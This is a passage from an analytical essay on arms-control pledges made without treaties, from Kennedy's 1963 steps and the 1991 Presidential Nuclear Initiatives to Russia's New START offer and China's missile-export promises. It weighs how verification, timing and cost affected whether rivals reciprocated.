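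Money mattered to both sides. The American budget deficit had reached $200 billion, and earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding the three missile programmes that Bush then cancelled. In Moscow, a Communist Party official named Vitaly Kataev estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill suggest that the prospect of savings may have won over some sceptics, but Kataev's estimate cannot have helped persuade them because he produced it eleven days after the speech.

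Neither side was in the middle of a build-up. The Soviet Union had no new long-range missiles or bombers under development, and the United States had largely completed the expansion begun under Reagan. American forces had also just shown in the Gulf War how much they could do with precise conventional weapons. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how much any of this influenced the two presidents.

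The Soviet answer still took some persuasion at home. According to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, many senior political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine. They also seriously considered giving up all the country's nuclear bombers, until the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

#### Cuts that nobody could verify

Corin estimates that the initiatives led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. The total depends on how many the Soviet Union had to begin with. Estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University, which Corin cites, put the American stock at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. The Soviet stock fell from somewhere between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. The reductions total about 16,900 if the lowest Soviet figure is right and 23,600 if the highest is. Sokov and Potter,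 who cite an estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet weapons, say that the two countries cut at least 25,000.

The American record is clearer, though not entirely consistent. Between December 1990 and December 1994 the whole US nuclear stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell by about half, from 21,392 warheads to 10,979. The United States finished withdrawing its tactical weapons in 1992. It planned to complete the promised destruction by 1998 but took until 2003, apparently because of technical and financial constraints, including limited capacity to dismantle warheads. Handler found that the United States had promised to destroy 850 Lance missile warheads, but official records showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

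The two governments at first sent each other detailed progress reports, but the Russian ones became less and less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped. From 1997 Russia and NATO shared the percentages they had cut, but this ended after the Kosovo war of 1999. In 2004 Russia announced that it had reduced Soviet tactical weapons by 75 per cent, but did not reveal the starting number. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates of the Soviet stock from 12,000 to nearly 21,700. A 75 per cent cut would therefore leave between 3,000 and about 5,400 weapons.

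The size of the promise was just as uncertain. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that Gorbachev's measures would destroy almost 75 per cent of the tactical warheads, though the agency doubted that he could carry them out. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who was in charge of storing Russia's warheads, said that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had together promised only 64 per cent. A 75 per cent cut therefore roughly met the promise by the CIA's estimate but went well beyond it by Verkhovtsev's.

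The governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. American officials took it to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the weapons, while Russia included any store under Verkhovtsev's department, even one at a naval base. Verkhovtsev said that Russia could put the weapons back on ships if necessary. The United States had left itself similar freedom by promising to keep its own weapons off ships only in "normal circumstances".

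Late in 2004 a Russian foreign ministry official described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture that did not bind Russia. In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly whether it had destroyed several classes of weapon. Sokov and Potter think that Russia probably completed its cuts two or three years after it had stopped considering itself bound. In February 2018 the foreign ministry declared the initiatives "fully relevant" again. As far as outsiders can tell, Russia went on reducing the weapons throughout, despite these changes in its position on the pledge.

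Everyone Koch interviewed for her study considered the initiatives a success. The United States had been willing to act alone and had not expected such a full response, so even incomplete Russian cuts seemed much better than none. Although some of those interviewed were officials judging their own government's policy, their reasoning is sound for a country that loses nothing if its rival cheats. It would do little to reassure a country whose safety depended on the rival's cuts.

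#### Attempts to repeat it

In November 2001 President George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that the United States was prepared to cut its arsenal by two-thirds, and proposed that both countries make cuts without a formal agreement, as his father had done. Putin was willing to match the cuts but wanted a binding treaty. They compromised on the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which was so short that it resembled a joint statement. In 2013 President Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limit on long-range warheads by about a third. Russia refused to go lower unless the two sides also dealt with missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

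When the US Senate approved the New START treaty in December 2010, it required the president to seek verifiable negotiated cuts in tactical weapons. Koch reads this as a warning against another exchange of unilateral pledges, and she concludes that the initiatives of 1991 and 1992 will almost certainly remain unique. Sokov and Potter are less pessimistic, but they expect Russia to respond only if an American offer addresses Russia's concerns or at least does not make them worse.

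### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too. Five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on an emergency hotline. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated a treaty, which they signed on 5 August. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, adds that both sides later cut their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe.

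In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of the idea behind GRIT. He thought the experiment ended largely because it had worked too well. The American government thought public hopes for further agreements were getting out of hand, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Bunn thinks Etzioni overlooked the steps that continued under President Johnson.

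The speed of the Soviet answer makes Etzioni's reading plausible but does not prove it. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and each may have wanted to reduce the danger whatever the other did. Khrushchev could hardly have reviewed his bomber programme in five days, so he had probably either decided to stop production already or found it easy to give up. Kennedy's pledge restricted him little, because underground tests continued. Both leaders could later resume what they had stopped.

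The test pledge was easy to check because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect. That may be why it became a treaty in eight weeks. The other gestures were harder to measure and remained informal.

### Bomb material in 1964

Johnson made the first offer, about three months before he and Khrushchev announced joint cuts in the production of fissile material in April 1964. The American cuts were large, but they affected only new production. A country that already has enough material for thousands of weapons can slow production for years without becoming weaker.

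The Soviet Union could follow American production through public budgets and plant closures. The United States could look for signs that work on Khrushchev's two new reactors had stopped, but it could not measure his unspecified cut in uranium. Neither leader set an end date. The arrangement could therefore gradually end without a breach that either side could identify.

Gorbachev proposed a formal agreement to end production in October 1991, and Yeltsin repeated the proposal in January 1992. The Bush administration did not pursue it. President Clinton proposed a treaty for all countries in September 1993, but by 2018 the United Nations disarmament conference in Geneva had still not begun negotiations. Johnson and Khrushchev had settled for much less than a complete ban in about three months.

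### The halt to nuclear tests since 1991

Gorbachev moved first on nuclear testing by announcing a one-year halt in the same speech that answered Bush. He gave up little at the time, because the Soviet Union had not tested a nuclear weapon since October 1990. Bush had told him by telephone on 27 September that the United States was "reluctant on testing", and the American government did not match the halt.

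Congress answered Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, which worked by giving one part of the American government an argument to use against another. The physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, writes that the halt and Yeltsin's later extension of it prompted members of both parties to introduce a bill suspending American tests. Bush signed it into law on 2 October 1992, almost exactly a year after Gorbachev's speech.

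In 1996 the United States and Russia also signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force, so their informal halts still matter. Koch wrote in 2018 that the last test the Soviet Union or Russia had acknowledged was in October 1990. Bidgood and Revill wrote in 2026 that the United States had upheld its own moratorium since 1992, even through the false alarm of 1997.

This record fits the theory of repeated games well, because each side can detect a large test quickly and still has time to respond. Very small tests are harder to detect, but a side that cheats also gains less from them.

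### Did they give up only what they no longer wanted?

The four cases differ in what the first mover risked and how easily the rival could check:

| Case | First mover and its cost | Visible to the rival | Time to the answer | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's steps, 1963 | United States: low, since underground tests continued | Atmospheric tests, yes | 5 days | A treaty replaced the test pledge; politics slowed the other steps |
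| Bomb material, 1964 | United States: large cuts, but only in new production | Reactors better than uranium | About 3 months | No announced end |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | United States: low for most weapons | Poorly | 8 days | Russia disowned its pledge in 2004 and reaffirmed it in 2018 |
| Test moratoria, from 1991 | Soviet Union: low at first | Yes, except for very small tests | 12 months | American halt still holding in 2026 |

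Sceptics argue that both countries would have made the cuts in the 1991 and 1992 initiatives anyway. Corin cites Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, who said in 1999 that Russia would have declared the weapons obsolete and dismantled them without any pledge. The United States had already retired several types, including its nuclear mines. A study for General Colin Powell, the head of the American armed forces, had found nuclear artillery troublesome, expensive and largely outdated. The navy wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program".

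Some Soviet concessions changed even less. Gorbachev took his bombers off alert, but Koch points out that they were not routinely on alert. The submarines he withdrew were due to be eliminated under START. His lower warhead limit also reflected existing plans, because the Soviet Union could not afford to keep as many warheads as the treaty allowed.

If the sceptics are right, neither of the games described earlier applies, because a government that would rather scrap a weapon whatever its rival does has no dilemma for a pledge to solve. The speed of the answers gives the sceptics some support, since a government rarely makes a painful sacrifice in eight days. Their view would also explain why the pledges survived without verification, since neither side would have had much to gain by cheating.

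However, some influential American officials did want to keep these weapons. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, and his staff regarded tactical weapons stationed abroad as essential for protecting and reassuring allies. Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, strongly opposed Powell's proposal to abolish nuclear artillery. In 1991 the military chiefs suggested getting rid of all tactical weapons at sea, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on storing many of the cruise missile warheads. The government did not decide to retire those until 2010, nineteen years after the armed forces had been willing to give them up. A government may therefore be slow to destroy a weapon even when its armed forces do not want it.

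The sceptics also cannot easily explain the timing. In July 1990 NATO had called for the removal of nuclear artillery from Europe, but only as part of an agreement between Washington and Moscow. Without Bush's decision, the shells might have stayed there until a treaty was signed, and the Soviet Union collapsed before signing one. The exchange also made it easier for Moscow to collect warheads from republics that were about to leave the union. George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas of the Atlantic Council argue that Bush aimed to encourage Soviet reductions, not to change American forces. Even if he gave up little of value, it was enough to get a response from a government already looking for a safe way to cut its arsenal.

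The American test moratorium is the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. The Bush administration considered testing necessary, continued it for a year after Gorbachev's halt, and stopped only when Congress passed a law. The Soviet pledge therefore seems to have helped end testing that the administration still wanted, though this depended on Congress being able to overrule the administration.

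## Historical cases in which the rival did not answer or broke its word

The halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev announced in 1991 was his second. He had first stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the United States went on testing and the Soviet halt ended after nineteen months. On at least five occasions since 1958, restraint without a treaty has gone without a proper answer or ended in a broken promise:

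| Case | First mover and its cost | Visible to the rival | Weapons development at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Soviet Union: high, since both sides wanted to test | Explosions mostly, preparations hardly | Both had new designs to try | Soviet Union resumed after almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | United States: low | Destruction of stocks, but not the absence of secret work | American programme small, Soviet one stagnant | Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded |
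| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Soviet Union: low at first, rising with each renewal | Yes | Soviet build-up slowing, American one in full swing | United States kept testing; talks came later |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 2019–25 | Russia: low if it had few to deploy | Partly | Both developing new missiles | Russia ended its pledge |
| New START limits, from 2026 | Russia: low in the short term | Launchers better than warheads | Both modernising | No formal American answer |

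### The test moratorium of 1958–1961

Khrushchev announced a halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, but the two sides did not stop together until that autumn. After their leaders exchanged letters, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed in August to negotiate, and talks opened in Geneva in October, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. The last American test before the halt took place on 30 October.

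The negotiators made some progress on detecting high-altitude tests but could not agree about underground tests. In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would begin by banning tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused. A month later the Soviet Union proposed a voluntary halt to all major tests, and the Western powers refused because they could not adequately detect cheating. Bowdoin College's *beneath the surface nuclear testing moves underground* (2023) suggests that Moscow opposed inspections partly because spies might discover it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

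People on both sides wanted to test. Burr and Montford (2003) describe the pressure on Eisenhower and then Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. In July 1961 a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured testing by two to one. Khrushchev had vowed for months not to be the first to resume testing, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961).

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it began the next day. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports 31 Soviet tests in three months, including a 58-megaton bomb about 4,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Khrushchev blamed the French tests and Western threats of war over his plans for a German peace treaty. He had reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers tested, so he could claim he had not broken his original pledge, but the resumption is harder to reconcile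 with his more recent vows.

Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation" (Realtime1960s, *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*). A series of 31 tests takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly working on it while Khrushchev was still promising restraint. The Americans knew about the breach immediately but were much less prepared to test. They set off a small underground explosion on 15 September and did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed. Some of that delay was due to Kennedy's choice to try diplomacy first.

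In the repeated-play model, retaliation begins as soon as a party sees a breach. In 1961 the Soviet Union gained several months beyond that because the pledge covered nuclear test explosions but not preparations for them. The Soviet Union and the United States already had large arsenals, so this head start did not decide the arms race.

Jack Matlock, who advised President Reagan on the Soviet Union, recalled that many officials in the 1980s distrusted any test moratorium without verification. They remembered 1961, when Moscow resumed testing, and were determined "never to be taken in again". But better detection of explosions would not have helped in 1961, since Moscow had announced its tests beforehand. Inspectors at the test sites might have noticed the preparations, and the United States could have shortened its own delay in resuming tests by keeping a test series ready.

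### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He hoped that other countries would follow but set no condition. American officials do not seem to have discussed the decision with Moscow beforehand.

Bidgood and Revill judge that Nixon had little to lose strategically by giving up biological weapons. The US Army believed, after extensive trials on land and at sea, that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. But Nixon's scientific advisers considered the weapons slow to act, unreliable in the field and hard to store, and the country already had a huge nuclear arsenal. Officials also worried that many poorer countries could make biological weapons. Nixon faced protests at home and abroad over American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam,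 and he wanted to look like a peacemaker. He kept the country's chemical weapons, which his advisers valued more.

The United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971. The press reported the work widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of the converted sites.

The Soviet Union responded well on paper. It had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it proposed a separate biological ban. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts. Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that they had removed two provisions from an earlier British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

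By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight plants stood ready for war and together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

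In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories in the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Less than three months after the last of these approaches, he answered Bush's cuts in tactical nuclear weapons with a voluntary pledge, which his government probably carried out in large part. It made that pledge while it was violating a binding treaty, the convention that made biological weapons illegal. The convention had no inspections, so other countries could check compliance no better than they could have checked a parallel commitment.

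#### Why the display did not persuade Moscow

A government that destroys its stockpile in public still cannot prove that it has no other weapons. Soviet officials knew how easy a biological programme was to hide, because they hid much of their own in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. A suspicious observer could also cite the American defensive research that Nixon had allowed as grounds for doubt.

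Zilinskas (2016) tries to reconstruct how Moscow reached its decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. By the late 1960s the Soviet programme was producing little, and some defence officials thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their view.

General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, needed an answer to these critics. Zilinskas thinks he probably argued that Washington had lied and moved its weapons work to private companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, so it was unlikely to correct him. In 1970 an American army journal had also published an article on "ethnic weapons", biological weapons that would harm only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved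 of the idea, and Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one.

Smirnov had an ally in Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons, but he realised that the leadership would pay for genetic engineering if he presented it as a military necessity, which gave him a motive that no American display of restraint could have removed.

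American intelligence made matters worse. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

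Historians differ over the deception's effect. Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme published that year, wrote that it may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. He based this conclusion on interviews with former officials. He also pointed out that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the false messages, but those papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision. The two claims could both be true if the messages influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it kept a programme.

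Even if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon, they might still have gone ahead. In Zilinskas's account, the weapons were attractive because the programme would probably stay secret and rivals would have no defences against them. These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Sergei Rogov, a Russian expert on the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did to prove their case. Suspicion and opportunism would have led to the same programme, and the papers that might show which mattered more are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who were not cleared to see the high-level decisions.

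The deception harmed the United States less than the size of the Soviet programme suggests. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so they mainly endangered Europe and China. The United States could also still threaten nuclear retaliation, which was one reason it had been willing to disarm alone.

### Gorbachev's first test moratorium, 1985–1987

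Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August 1985 until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He renewed the halt several times, although the United States conducted more than 20 tests while it was in force. It ended after another American test in February 1987. Gorbachev said he wanted to break a "vicious circle" in arms control. A Soviet document from 1986 also shows an interest in using test limits to hold back American work on space weapons.

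Reagan's officials took Gorbachev's announcement for propaganda, partly because of how he made it. He wrote to Reagan on 28 July and went public the next day, which Matlock called the usual Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. But the Americans did much the same, hurrying to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada so that they could announce the invitation before Gorbachev spoke. The Soviet news agency TASS then dismissed their offer as a distraction.

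The two countries were also at different stages of weapons development. The United States had begun a large nuclear build-up in 1981, with a new bomber, the MX missile and cruise missiles for submarines. The Soviet build-up had started in the late 1970s and had slowed considerably. Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so that a mutual halt would have stopped the United States from catching up.

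If that was true, Moscow at first gave up little by halting its tests, and the halt was a weak signal of sincerity. The sacrifice grew with every renewal, since the Soviet Union went without tests while the United States continued. Osgood had recommended this kind of persistence. Over nineteen months it should have made Gorbachev's pledge more believable, but that would not have been enough to change American policy. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. A government with that policy would have refused even a perfectly verified halt, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether Washington believed Gorbachev.

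#### What came later

Between July 1986 and July 1987, experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva to discuss nuclear testing. In September 1987 the governments agreed to start full negotiations. They visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and later that year carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. This work helped them ratify two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. The treaties took effect in December 1990.

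Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to these results by putting test limits back on the agenda. They cite Alan Collins, who argues that Soviet persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. They also quote Goldstein and Freeman's observation that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, allies and a few officials in Washington.

But in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites. The 1988 experiment therefore came at least as much from an American idea as from the Soviet halt. Tong Zhao, an arms control analyst who contributed to the same UNIDIR publication, credits Washington for engaging Moscow on the technical problem of verification instead of simply rejecting the moratorium. The general improvement in relations after 1985 could also have produced the talks, even without a halt to testing.

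### Russia's missile moratorium, 2019–2025

On 2 February 2019, a day after the United States announced that it would leave the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles in any region. In September, President Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries about the pledge. In October 2020, he added an assurance about cruise missiles in European Russia and offered mutual inspections.

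The moratorium offer did not resolve the quarrel over the range of Russia's 9M729 missile. If the Americans were right about the range, any 9M729s already deployed would have broken the moratorium from the first day, while by Russia's account the missile had never fallen under it. According to Dmitry Stefanovich, the United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. By then, it had formed new army units for such weapons and was developing missiles of its own.

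Stefanovich argues that Russia deployed no missiles of this kind on a meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, and that its pledge somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He does not compare this with what Russia would have done without the pledge, and Russia may have had few such missiles to deploy.

The two governments had not agreed on what counted as deployment. The United States sent missile launchers abroad temporarily, and in November 2024 Russia fired its new Oreshnik intermediate-range missile in combat. Stefanovich does not count that launch as a deployment, but a country within the missile's range might. Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025 and put the Oreshnik into service in Belarus in December. As in 1961, the pledge had left room to prepare, since Russia could develop and test the missiles while it was in force. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had attacked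 it with the 9M729. Stefanovich points out that the moratorium had already ended by then.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not admit American inspectors while the West was seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He promised to stay within the limits anyway. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, if the United States did too.

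President Trump turned the proposal down. He called New START badly negotiated and wanted a new agreement that included China, which refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. The news site Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi were discussing an informal deal that would last at least six months, but Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he could hardly imagine an informal extension in this field. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, described something close to one. Speaking six days after the treaty expired, he said Russia would still keep its pledge as long as the United States did not exceed the limits. He added that Washington seemed "in no hurry" to abandon them, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

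Höller (2026) points out in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that each country now has to judge the other's compliance from intelligence alone. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they cannot easily tell how many warheads a missile carries. Either side could add stored warheads to its missiles without building anything new.

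The wording of the pledge also makes it easy for Russia to abandon. In 2018 its foreign ministry claimed that the United States was already 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. According to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), a Russian state media summary, the ministry said Washington had wrongly stopped counting some of them because it had converted them, including 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers. Washington maintained that it had met the limits. If Russia went back to its own count, it could declare that the condition was not met even if the United States had deployed nothing new.

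Both countries still seemed to be keeping to the limits in March 2026. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the two governments were not discussing the matter, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The halt to nuclear tests has also become less secure. CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reports that in October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Putin then asked his officials for proposals on resuming Russian tests.

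On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The one-year pledge he originally offered runs out in February 2027, but Lavrov's version has no end date.

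### Inferences from three famous cases

Bidgood and Revill compare the biological renunciation of 1969 and the test moratorium of 1985 with the successful nuclear initiatives of 1991. They advise a government that wants a response to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, to choose steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and to tell the rival privately before the public announcement.

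The advice on timing has the best support. The United States was in the middle of a build-up in 1985, but by 1991 both countries had largely finished theirs. Russia's two recent offers fit this pattern, since they came while both sides were developing or modernising weapons. A lull in development can end suddenly, though. Soviet work on biological weapons had stagnated by the late 1960s, but genetic engineering then gave the programme's supporters a reason to restart it.

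The evidence that costly, irreversible steps persuade a rival is weaker. The United States destroyed its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly built more of its own. In 1991 Bush made mostly modest sacrifices, and Gorbachev answered within days. The theory of costly signals may still be right, because neither case tested it well. The United States had placed little value on its biological weapons, and by 1991 Gorbachev hardly needed convincing.

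It is also hard to attribute much of the difference between 1985 and 1991 to private notice. Reagan had a day's warning, more than Gorbachev later got from Bush. Bush and Gorbachev had also known each other since 1985 and had just cooperated over the Gulf War, whereas most of Reagan's officials barely knew Gorbachev when he announced his first moratorium. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge they cannot tell whether Bush's briefing and telephone call, the good relationship or the size of the cuts made his offer more convincing. The Soviet economy was also in much worse trouble by 1991, and with so many differences between only two cases, nobody can tell which one mattered.

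Judgments of a case can also change over time. In 1972 Nixon's renunciation looked like a success, because it had helped produce a treaty that banned a class of weapons. Twenty years later Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it. Gorbachev's moratorium looked like a failure when it ended in 1987, but by 1990 it seemed to have been of some use. Bidgood and Revill conclude that responses often come late and indirectly. This may well be true, but it makes failure hard to establish, because supporters of an unanswered pledge can always say that its effects are still to come.

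All three cases involve the same two countries and are well known because the stakes were so high. A collection by Ramberg, Druckman and colleagues on arms control without negotiation ranges more widely, with chapters on nuclear self-restraint by Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and Germany, nuclear-free zones in the South Pacific, and limits to arms sales. In the annex to the UNIDIR study, the political scientist Rabia Akhtar adds the separate moratoria on nuclear testing that India and Pakistan have kept since 1998, despite repeated crises and very little trust. Their record fits poorly with Bidgood and Revill's view that a rival needs a fair amount of trust to read a pledge correctly.

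Bidgood and Revill call their conclusions hypotheses and warn against generalising from them. The 1958 moratorium and Russia's two recent pledges add examples, but the sample is still not representative. Historians have little reason to record a small gesture that a rival ignored, so nobody knows how often rivals answer such pledges.

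## Nonproliferation regimes: whether restraint by some brought in others

Most of the pledges described so far involved two or three rivals. Restraint on exports needs more participants, because a buyer refused by one supplier can go to another. Since the 1970s, supplier states have dealt with this through informal groups, whose members adopt the same export rules as national policy and then try to get outsiders to follow them.

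### How a supplier group works

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987, after four years of talks. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. In 1993 the members extended the rules to missiles meant for chemical or biological weapons.

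The MTCR has guidelines and a technical list of controlled items, but it is not a treaty and places no legal duties on its members. Category I covers complete missiles above the threshold, their main subsystems and the factories that make them, and members almost always refuse to export these. Category II covers parts and materials that often have civilian uses, and members have more freedom to approve those exports. Each government writes the rules into its own law and decides on its own licences. It can therefore hold a company to account for breaking the rules, but no designated body does the same when a government breaks them.

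The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime make parallel commitments under a common text, which supplies the agreed definitions that separate pledges usually lack. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new member or a change to the list of controlled items. Consensus became even harder to reach in 2022, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022), because Russia had invaded Ukraine and both countries are members. *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, from the Arms Control Association, suggests letting a majority or two-thirds of the members decide some questions.

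The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) does the same for nuclear materials and equipment. Supplier states formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under its present rules, members normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that have placed all their nuclear activities under international inspection.

Restraint by a regime's members makes staying out more profitable. Suppose five countries each sell two missiles a year and four of them stop. The fifth could then sell up to ten a year, probably at a higher price. Unless it also fears the spread of missiles, the others' restraint gives it a reason to keep selling.

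### China's three promises

China began as one of the MTCR's targets, since the founders wanted to keep missile technology away from it. By the early 1990s it was also selling missiles, parts or technology to Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria, according to Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, which argued in 2004 for letting China join. The United States used sanctions to make China follow the guidelines from outside, and three similar bargains followed:

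| Date | American pressure | China's promise | What China received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions in 1991 | To abide by the MTCR guidelines | End of the sanctions |
| October 1994 | Sanctions in August 1993, over parts of M-11 missiles sold to Pakistan | Not to export surface-to-surface missiles covered by the MTCR | End of the sanctions |
| November 2000 | Possible sanctions over transfers to Pakistan and Iran | Not to export missile parts and technology covered by the MTCR | No sanctions, and new licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets |

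Wolfsthal (1994) remarked in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that history had repeated itself with the second bargain. Scoblic (2000) reported the third in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

China had won relief from sanctions three times by making much the same promise. A state that expects to escape a penalty by renewing its promise loses little by breaking it.

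China's promises did become more exact, however. Its 2000 promise adopted the MTCR's threshold of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, as the Arms Control Association noted. In August 2002 China published a list of missile-related goods that companies could export only with government approval, which gave officials a legal basis for stopping a sale.

The sales continued. In September 2001, ten months after the third bargain, the United States imposed new sanctions, and plans to discuss more satellite launches came to nothing. Zaborsky counted ten rounds of American sanctions by 2004, three of them in the previous year. The sanctions had limited effect because most of the targeted firms did no business with American companies. Congressional Research Service (2005) cited the head of American intelligence, who still called China a "key supplier" of weapons technology. It also described a trend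 towards ambiguous technical aid and buyers making more of their own missiles. China may have kept its promise about complete missiles better than the one about parts and know-how, which are harder to detect.

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004, but the members could not agree to admit it when they met in Seoul that October. Ten other applicants, including Romania and Slovenia, failed at about the same time, so China's record was probably not the only obstacle to enlargement. The members did not take up China's application in 2005. According to an Arms Control Association article reposted by China Digital Times, American and British officials said in interviews that they still doubted whether China was carrying out its pledges. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still listed the application as under review in April 2026.

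### Why the nuclear group admitted China

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in May 2004, two months before China applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which did not admit it. China had the same government and reputation in both cases, so the different outcomes must be due mainly to differences between the nuclear and missile trades.

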